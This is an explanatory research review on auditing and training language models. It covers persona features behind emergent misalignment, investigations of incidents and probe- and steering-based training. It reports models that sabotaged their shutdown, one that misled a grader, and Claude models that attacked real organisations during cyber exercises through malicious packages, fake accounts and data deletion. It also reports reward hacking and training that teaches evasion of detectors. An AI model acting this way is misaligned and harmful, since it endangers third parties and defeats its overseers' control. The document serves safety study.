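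The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Acting as a character who gives bad advice makes the model more likely to produce the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, so training strengthens that character, including its other habits. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, although it gives the model only a score and no malicious text to copy. Some reasoning models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their chain of thought.

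In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a model with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

A persona is probably more like a set of learned habits than an explicit objective. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. Different training data activated different mixtures of these features, and no single feature matched the behaviour of any fine-tuned model. An auditor would therefore be wrong to assume that these models had learned a single goal.

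The features could still give an early warning. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the misalignment test detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned reward hacking. That model scored 0% on the same test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it readily, and were comparing models separated by only a short period of training.

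### Unstated reasoning about graders

A model trained toward almost any goal might instead learn to please whoever grades its work, because both goals earn the same reward as long as the grader makes no mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which the two goals conflicted. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, a kind of shorthand for longer code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Mythos Preview didn't write down any reasoning about deceiving a grader, but the NLA's descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a trick to mislead it.

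Comparing the line with the rest of the script was enough to show that it was false. The NLA added a motive, which matters because a model might have written the same line by mistake. But NLAs often produce false details, and the motive could be one of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check such details only when they were about the text.

The odd-number test, in which a system prompt rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers, gives better causal evidence. Without the reward, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made odd answers more common again, although the edit did not mention any particular answer. An earlier experiment changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a planned rhyme, and steering with that edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. The "penalty" edit can't have worked that way, so it probably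 altered how Opus 4.6 represented the reward.

It is much less clear that Opus 4.6 has a general goal of earning reward. The system prompt stated the reward, and Opus 4.6 may have treated it as a request from the developer for even numbers. The evidence would be stronger if the model sought out a grader's preferences and followed them in many settings, as the model with the planted objective did in the auditing game.

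### What a full verification would need

Verifying which goal a model learned requires a definition of "goal", and there is no settled one for language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that there is no established way to attribute goals reliably to AI agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they studied the open model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid to a goal square. It usually did this well, but in 17% of runs it also picked up a key that opened nothing, perhaps because keys tend to matter in games. Whether "collect keys" counts as one of the model's goals depends on the definition used.

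The auditor would then have to find where the model represents the goal, and distinguish this from what it merely knows. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate position of the goal square. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on this map, and some apparent mistakes made sense on it. This suggests that the model was pursuing the goal with an imperfect picture of the grid. However, its moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, so the map doesn't capture everything that guided them.

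Next, the auditor would have to show that this representation drives the model's choices and that no other goal competes with it. Researchers have shown that the representation drives choices fairly well for the Sokoban agents and partly for the maze agent. Arghal and colleagues could change GPT-OSS-20B's moves only by patching every layer at once, which gives little evidence about where the goal is. Ruling out competing goals is harder for all of these models. Even in the Sokoban network, 21 channels had no clear interpretation.

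Finally, the result has to hold in situations that nobody tested. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to predict these from a model's training history. They trained 108 small maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, most of them on one object and then another. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects in 276 new environments. If its preferences are coherent, one score per object should predict them all:

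*chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others, although nothing in training required the agents to be consistent. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young also built a model with only a few variables. It predicted these preferences well from the training history alone, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

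These agents only had to choose between coloured shapes, and their training had at most two stages. Their preferences depended more on shape than on colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. Even simple rules about which feature an agent will pursue may therefore not hold for other agents. Language models go through far more varied training, and nobody has yet made comparable predictions for them.

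For now, developers can test a language model for rival goals that they can name. If the rival goal is to please the grader, they can build tasks where the grader rewards the wrong answer, see which answer the model gives, and use an NLA or steering to check whether a representation of the grader influenced that answer. This can provide good evidence against that goal in those tasks, but it doesn't rule out rival goals that nobody thought of.

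## Explaining a harmful action after it happens

Explaining an incident is easier than verifying a model's goals because investigators only have to account for one action that has already happened. The explanation matters because the right response depends on whether the model was scheming or confused, as in Google DeepMind's example of the security hole.

### How to investigate an incident

Investigators start by saving what they need to rerun the incident, including the exact version of the model, its settings, and the full transcript with the system prompt, written reasoning and tool results. They don't need to save the activations, because running the same model on the same tokens produces nearly the same ones. The settings can matter a great deal. For example, researchers could not reproduce the odd-number test on Claude Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's public interface.

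They then try to reproduce the action by restarting the model many times from a point shortly before it, which shows whether the original run was typical. Another model imitates the tools so that the reruns can't harm anyone. In one of the 2026 incidents described below, a model stopped attacking a company after recognising that it was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

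Next, the investigators write down rival explanations and work out where their predictions differ.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Scheming | The action is more common when the model expects nobody to notice, and the model tries to conceal it |
| Confusion | Correcting the model's mistake stops the action |
| Conflicting instructions | Saying which instruction takes priority stops the action |
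| Faulty training data | The action also appears in other prompts that resemble the faulty examples, and a search of the data finds such examples |

The investigators read the transcript, and the activations if necessary, for evidence for each explanation. They then change the suspected cause and see whether the action changes. Finally, they check the result with a second method that is unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. More than one explanation may be right, since a confused model can also be reckless.

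### Resisting shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that some models had sabotaged their own shutdown. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they received a warning that their computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. Some altered the shutdown script and carried on, which looked like self-preservation.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that the model's written reasoning was mostly about finishing the problems. The prompt had told it to finish them, but not what to do if that conflicted with allowing the shutdown. When they added that allowing the shutdown took precedence, Gemini stopped resisting, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

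Rajamanoharan and Nanda explained a model's interference with a shutdown without white-box tools. One change to the prompt stopped the behaviour, as expected if conflicting instructions were the cause. However, Palisade later found that some models still interfered with a shutdown after being explicitly told not to.

Reading the transcript and varying the prompt are usually enough to explain a harmful action if the possible explanations predict different responses to a changed prompt and the model's response matches only one prediction. White-box tools are more useful when the written reasoning omits the cause or can't be trusted. They may also help when the model recognises the rerun as a test, since it might behave well for that reason alone.

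### Replies in the wrong language

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, so the model might have been following a stereotype.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reason to doubt that the word "vodka" caused the model to reply in Russian, because the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

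According to the descriptions, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This is a strange inference from an English message. But the researchers later found training pairs in which the prompt had been translated and the answer had not, and the inference would have helped the model predict those answers.

Finding those mismatched pairs is better evidence than more NLA descriptions would have been, because the search did not depend on the NLA. But it doesn't prove that the pairs caused the behaviour. Retraining the model without them would test that more directly.

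NLAs also helped trace another odd behaviour to the training data. Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, to a maths problem while its working kept producing the right one, 24. The researchers had already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

### The tool that returned 492

While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case where a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

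The model might have deliberately misled the user about the tool's result, failed to take in the result, or given more weight to its own calculation. The NLA's descriptions supported the last explanation, suggesting that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and returned to that number when it answered. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

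An attribution graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its answer, 491, it drew on both this earlier calculation and the tool's result, but more strongly on the calculation.

The graph does not explain why the model did not mention the discrepancy. The system prompt said that the user could not see the tool's output, for security reasons, but also told the model to report results accurately. Investigators could change the part about security to see whether it discouraged the model from mentioning the discrepancy. They could also test the main explanation, that the model relied on its own calculation, without white-box tools. If that explanation is right, the model should report the tool's number when given a problem too hard for it to solve without code.

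### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

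In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such a strong claim about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. AISI had been more cautious about a separate incident in its own tests. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the model had understood that its actions were real.

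In Anthropic's September assessment, researchers read the models' written reasoning, paused the transcripts to ask questions, and reran the models from edited transcripts. They also used NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word.

The methods that did not use activations were enough to identify the main cause of Claude Opus 4.7's harmful action. The model was attacking a fictional company when it found a real one with almost the same name. It downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Its reasoning described the website and its users as real, so it had not mistaken them for a simulation. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time.

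Anthropic then added different pieces of information to the transcript and measured how often the model acted against the real company.

| Added to the transcript | Runs with action against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

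Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, but adding evidence that the company was real had almost no effect. Most of the remaining actions in the 23% only read data. These results support the explanation that the model assumed it had permission. The model was still reckless, because it almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

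### What did Mythos 5 believe?

Claude Mythos 5's actions were much harder to explain. It reached the internet with credentials it had found during the exercise and published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the company's live database. Throughout, the model generally described its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning.

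If Mythos 5 had been genuinely confused, better evidence should have changed its behaviour. Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise such evidence. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result on its own, classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions came with reasoning that clearly identified the system as real.

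Anthropic then restarted the model from just before it committed to its plan and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of runs, about the same as without the added evidence. It stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated route in 22% of runs.

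The model's own recent actions also seemed to make it continue the attack. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when placed immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when placed three turns earlier.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic was less sure whether the model had privately doubted its claims. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when Anthropic said that the operators would not read the answer. The model may have been withholding doubts, but the wording of the question may also have suggested the answer.

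The white-box results weakly supported the same conclusion. The T-lens detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not.

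These descriptions are hard to interpret. For example, the model called a payment page simulated while the NLA described it as "a real Stripe Checkout page". The NLA's description could reflect the model's private belief, but the activation could also just have contained information about the page, which was real.

The NLA also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations. Anthropic found a stable sign of this in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) that called the model's actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise an answer that argues for continuing.

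Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But relying on written reasoning misled Anthropic in July, and the reruns with edited evidence did much to correct the mistake. Written reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the messages, tool calls and results.

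### A model that wanted a way out

In another incident, an internal research model lost access to its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically. It then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system.

Anthropic tested whether this happened partly because the model had no acceptable way to stop. It added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. In every run, the model then gave up within four turns of losing its target. The result is useful to people who design such exercises, and the test did not require access to activations.

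Anthropic also used NLAs to look for rationalisation in this model's answers. The model was asked what it would do if it knew for certain that its target was real, and in 225 of 300 answers it said it would not proceed. In 210 of those answers it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in only 10 of these 210 answers. Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped.

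That comparison makes the finding more credible, but how much depends on the number of answers in the comparison group. With only 15 answers, for example, there would be a 48% chance of finding no signs even if they were just as common there:

*(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48*

### AISI's investigation of Mythos 5

UK AISI deliberately gave several models internet access and ran one cybersecurity challenge with them 122 times. It found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the incident caused no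 real-world harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated this run mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, asking it questions, and rerunning it with simulated tools. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks it periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

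They also examined how the model justified its claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often pointed out that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random, some should have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more of these invalid justifications than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

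Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was to complete the task. They acknowledge that this is hard to establish because most of their evidence came from the model's own words.

They then tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so in 1% or fewer. The newer models were also much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. Using steering to reduce that awareness, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, could help researchers find out whether the better behaviour carries over.

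### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic also looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found no single one. Mild forms, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, appeared in about 2–3% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward such reasoning.

Anthropic did find one probable contributor, which was that the version of Mythos 5 it released had not been trained on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. Some of these tasks, for instance, were impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Anthropic also trained a version on these tasks but didn't release it, because it worried that the training made the model lazy and its employees found the other version more usable.

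Anthropic later tested the effect by continuing training from a midway checkpoint with a wider range of these tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 in simulated scenarios, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. This is stronger causal evidence than finding suspicious examples in the training data, because Anthropic changed the training and measured the result, although only on 12 scenarios. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake.

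## Using model internals as feedback in training

Anthropic reduced the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning by adding training tasks, without using the model's activations. Better data is the usual way to change what a model learns. Some researchers are now trying to use activations as well, mainly for faults that feedback on a model's answers can miss or encourage.

### Answers that only look good

Developers often train a model by having people, or other models, compare two answers and choose the better one. Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that this rewards answers that appear correct to the evaluator, whether or not they are correct. In one example, an entertainment app recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter. The company's finance chief asks the app's AI assistant whether anything unusual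 happened. The assistant can report the incident or say that everything is normal. An evaluator who hasn't seen the internal log may prefer the second answer, and training will then make answers like it more common.

The assistant has read the log, so it has information that the evaluator lacks. Getting a model to report such information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center set out in 2021. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, the system may represent the theft internally while the people still see a diamond.

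The overseers could train a "reporter", an added component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They want it to report what the system knows. But they can only label cases that they understand themselves, and in those cases a reporter that predicts what a human would believe gives the same answers. The two kinds of reporter disagree only when the camera misleads people, which is when the overseers most need the truth. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. If some labels are mistaken, training on them even favours the reporter that predicts human beliefs, because it reproduces the mistakes.

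Looking inside the system might help, because the two reporters probably use different information. One proposal is to prefer the reporter whose behaviour has the shortest explanation. An honest reporter only has to look up whether the diamond is there, while the other might look this up and then work out what a human would conclude. However, the second reporter could predict human beliefs from the camera image alone, without using the system's knowledge of the diamond, so its explanation might not be longer.

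A linear probe is a very simple reporter and has the same problem, because simple factual statements can't show whether it tracks what is true or what people commonly believe. The methods below use internal signals for narrower purposes and don't solve ELK. They differ in how much pressure training puts on those signals.

### Seeing what the data will teach

Researchers put the least pressure on an interpretability tool when they use it only to learn what training is doing. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, gives the example of a text in which a model does maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would teach the model to do maths, but also to talk like a pirate all the time.

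Goodfire split the effect of this text into SAE features. For each feature, it calculated

*effect = average over tokens of (feature's activation × (gradient · feature's direction))*

The gradient measures how a small change to the activations would change the training loss. Besides maths and pirate speech, the affected features included encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A researcher who sees this list can decide whether the text is worth using.

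Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, made such predictions for a whole dataset before training on it. They used Dolci, an open dataset of preferred and rejected answers, with the model Llama-3.1-8B. For each pair, they measured which SAE features were more active in the preferred answer. They then sorted the pairs into groups with similar content and compared each group with the rest:

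*Δ = average difference within the group − average difference in the other pairs*

The subtraction matters because preferred answers may activate more features simply by being longer. When the researchers trained the model, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much its features changed overall (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

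The analysis found that some preferred answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after training. Other groups of examples rewarded flattering answers to physics questions or links to sensitive resources. Nearly all such links in the model's own answers were invented.

This use doesn't reduce the model's capability because it doesn't change the training. It is also the easiest to reconcile with using better data, since its only purpose is to show developers which data to improve.

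### Filtering the data

Once developers know which examples teach an unwanted behaviour, they can remove them, which *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes as a direct way to limit unwanted generalisation. Bhalla and colleagues also tried removing individual tokens, which they chose using probes or SAE features. They wanted to stop Dolci from teaching the model to overuse bold text, emojis, tables and other formatting.

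Removing tokens worked well, usually with little loss of accuracy on general tests. But a linear probe trained to detect one kind of formatting often detected formatting in general, so filtering with it reduced the other kinds too. SAE features were more specific but removed less of the target. Developers can find bold text and emojis with a simple text search, so they don't need activations for this. Activations are more useful when a behaviour has no fixed wording, though token filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which may not depend on particular words.

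Filtering one dataset also can't remove what a model learned from an earlier one. Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found far more of these stories in data from an earlier training stage. Improving the data was the right approach in this case, but the researchers did it at too late a stage.

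### Preventative steering with persona vectors

Removing a training example also removes any useful lesson it contains. Preventative steering keeps the example and tries to stop the model from learning one particular trait from it. It uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or malice. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025.

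Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to build and use one. A model answers a set of questions with instructions to be evil, then with instructions not to be. A second model checks that the answers show the intended character. The persona vector, *v*, is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers. During fine-tuning, the researchers add it to the activations at every token, usually in one layer:

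*h′ = h + εv*

Here *ε* sets how strongly the vector is added during training. The vector is no longer added afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait needed to fit the training examples, there is less pressure for training to build that trait into the weights. This is why making a model more evil during training can help keep it from becoming evil.

Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on extremely malicious answers. Its score for evil, on a scale from 0 to 100, reached 91.7 without preventative steering and 33.3 with it. On milder data, steering reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3. Steering with a random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

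To test whether steering also blocks harmless learning, the researchers wrote every evil answer in capital letters and checked whether the model still picked up the capitals. Capitals made up 99.4% of the model's letters without steering and 50.8% with steering at the same strength as before. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the evil behavior but also blocked the capitals. A developer could avoid this trade-off by rewriting the answers to be harmless and leaving them in capitals.

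Ordinary training on this data pushed the activations further along the evil direction, and adding the vector reversed the push. When the researchers removed that part of the training signal, steering still protected the model, but less well, so the reversal explains only part of how the method works.

Inoculation prompting, a black-box method, uses the same idea. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt afterwards. In the test on extreme data, it reduced the evil score to 31.6, slightly lower than steering did. Steering was much better at removing a trait the model already had. When Grant and colleagues continued to train an evil model on evil data, steering left its score 61 points lower than unprotected training did, while inoculation prompting made a difference of less than one point. Inoculation prompting worked better with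 a single fixed prompt than with the three the researchers alternated between, but it was still much less effective than steering.

Inoculation prompting has its own side effects. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that a model may learn to show the unwanted trait only when something in the prompt triggers it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* cites evidence that harmless prompts similar to the inoculation prompt can bring the trait back, even when standard tests suggest that it is gone.

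Steering can also have side effects that standard tests miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either hallucination (making things up) or sycophancy, and varied the amount of steering. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs, but steering against hallucination changed how often the models complied with harmful requests.

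| Trained on hallucination data | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | Harmful requests that succeeded, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The models became much safer by this measure but still hallucinated heavily. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened their refusals, and steering may have counteracted that. But when Tang and colleagues steered Llama against sycophancy, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

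Another argument for improving the training data instead of steering is that researchers need a judge that can recognise the trait to build a persona vector, and they could use the same judge to filter the data. Steering makes more sense when the judge misses too many bad examples, or when the model also learns something valuable from those examples that would be hard to teach another way.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

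Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) takes a direction away instead of adding one. Researchers look for directions that represent unwanted concepts, then delete them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. For a direction *v* of length 1, this means

*h′ = h − (h · v)v*

The model has to learn the task without using that concept. Researchers then stop deleting the direction when they use the model.

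CAFT is well suited to reducing emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that training on insecure code can produce. Researchers might delete a feature like the "toxic persona" that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Helena Casademunt and colleagues, who introduced CAFT in 2025, reported that it reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or making the models worse at the task they were trained on.

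Deleting a concept's direction from the gradient is a similar method, but it works less well. Goodfire warns that if the data still requires the concept, the model will eventually find another way to express it. CAFT could have the same problem if the task required the concept. The insecure code task doesn't, because a model can learn to write bad code without becoming malicious.

Google DeepMind suggests testing methods of this kind by trying to change what a model learns from fine-tuning without changing the data or the loss. This isolates the contribution of the internals. But a developer with a real product can also change the data, for example by fixing or removing insecure code. CAFT is more useful when every example looks acceptable and the fault appears only in how the model generalises from them.

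### Rewarding a probe's verdict

Developers put much more pressure on a tool when its output becomes part of the reward. The simplest way is to subtract a score for the unwanted concept:

*r′ = r − λs*

Here *r* is the original reward, *s* is the score from a probe or an SAE feature, and *λ* sets how much *s* counts. Bhalla and colleagues used this method, called reward shaping, to restore the refusals that Dolci had weakened. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It could also teach the opposite of a lesson in the data, while filtering can only remove the lesson.

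Reward shaping had less effect on sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic before the preference training, and the preference data contained few clear examples. Reward shaping only returned sycophancy to its earlier level, and increasing *λ* further reduced accuracy without reducing sycophancy.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, used probes as the main reward to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model. Checking a long answer takes a lot of work because someone has to look up each claim. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a set of answers using web search, then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations.

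One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes then judge the retraction or correction:

*reward = legibility × relevance × probe's score*

A frozen copy of the original Gemma judges the first two. The probes in the reward also read this copy's activations as it processes the trained model's text, so the trained model can increase its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing how it represents a claim internally.

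The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model itself making fewer mistakes. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrected claims themselves. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Adding the same monitoring and inserted corrections to the original model, without the new training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 30%, so a large part of the benefit came from using probes while the model was running.

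The training had little effect on other abilities. Gemma's MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other tests changed by one point or less. Gemma also made about as many factual claims as before, so it did not avoid mistakes by saying less.

Gemini could instead check every correction during training, which would give better feedback. Prasad and colleagues estimate that this would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps, compared with $3,800 for the probes. This is the clearest case for using probes rather than better data, because the better data is available but costs about 90 times as much. The comparison depends on Gemini's judgement, since Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final model, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

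### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B programming problems with a loophole that let its code replace the function that tested it. The model tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of answers before training, and successfully used it in 79% after training.

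The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise cheating, then tried using it either to penalise flagged answers or to leave them out of the update. With the penalty, cheating fell to 0%, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training. With an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating averaged 15%, because the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. The researchers suggest that the probe may also have detected early signs of cheating, but they did not establish this.

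A penalty that is too small can fail even with a decent monitor:

*average reward for cheating = reward for passing − share caught × penalty*

If the penalty equals the reward and the monitor catches 80% of cases, cheating still earns a fifth of the full reward on average. When correct answers are rare, that may be more than the model's other answers earn, so training can continue to reinforce cheating.

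The less accurate the monitor was, the worse the model became at programming, probably because false alarms denied it reward for honest solutions. With perfectly accurate labels, the model programmed better than one trained without the loophole. A language model used as the judge also reduced cheating, but it reduced programming ability more than the probe did.

Closing the loophole is still the better solution, since models trained without it hardly ever cheated. Wong and colleagues also trained their probe on examples of this same hack, and a developer with such examples could have fixed the tests instead. Some hacks can be detected without a probe. In a small experiment, *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* compares a nearly perfect probe with a simple check of whether the model had copied a wrong answer from its prompt, and the check caught every case.

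A probe would be more valuable if it could find hacks that nobody had noticed. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports progress on this. Its researchers built a direction from simple, artificial examples of code. The ordinary web texts that activated it most were about topics such as manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, which suggests that it represents gaming a measure in general. Goodfire reports that its probes work well beyond their training examples and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss.

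The researchers studied Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, on common benchmarks for AI agents. They found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They count reasoning about hidden tests and copying memorised solutions as reward hacking, so these figures don't mean that the models broke into anything in most runs.

Goodfire's first proposal is to use the probes to pause training runs and find faulty or impossible tasks, so developers can fix them before continuing. This helps produce better data without rewarding the model for evading the probes. Goodfire is still studying how much this would reduce reward hacking.

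### Lie detectors in preference learning

Training a model against a detector can teach the model to evade the detector rather than behave well. Cundy and Gleave tested when this happens, using a lie detector and about 65,000 examples like the one with the entertainment app. Each example has a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt.

They assumed that most evaluators are cheap to employ and prefer a lie if they don't notice it, while a few expensive evaluators always notice. They used accurate labels for 5% of the examples to train a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probe then checked the other examples. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that the probe caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. The simulated evaluator chose between two answers with this probability:

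*chance of preferring the truth = e^(value of truth) / (e^(value of truth) + e^(value of lie))*

For a lie that the probe missed, this gives only 27%. The model could therefore still do best by lying whenever the detector would miss the lie.

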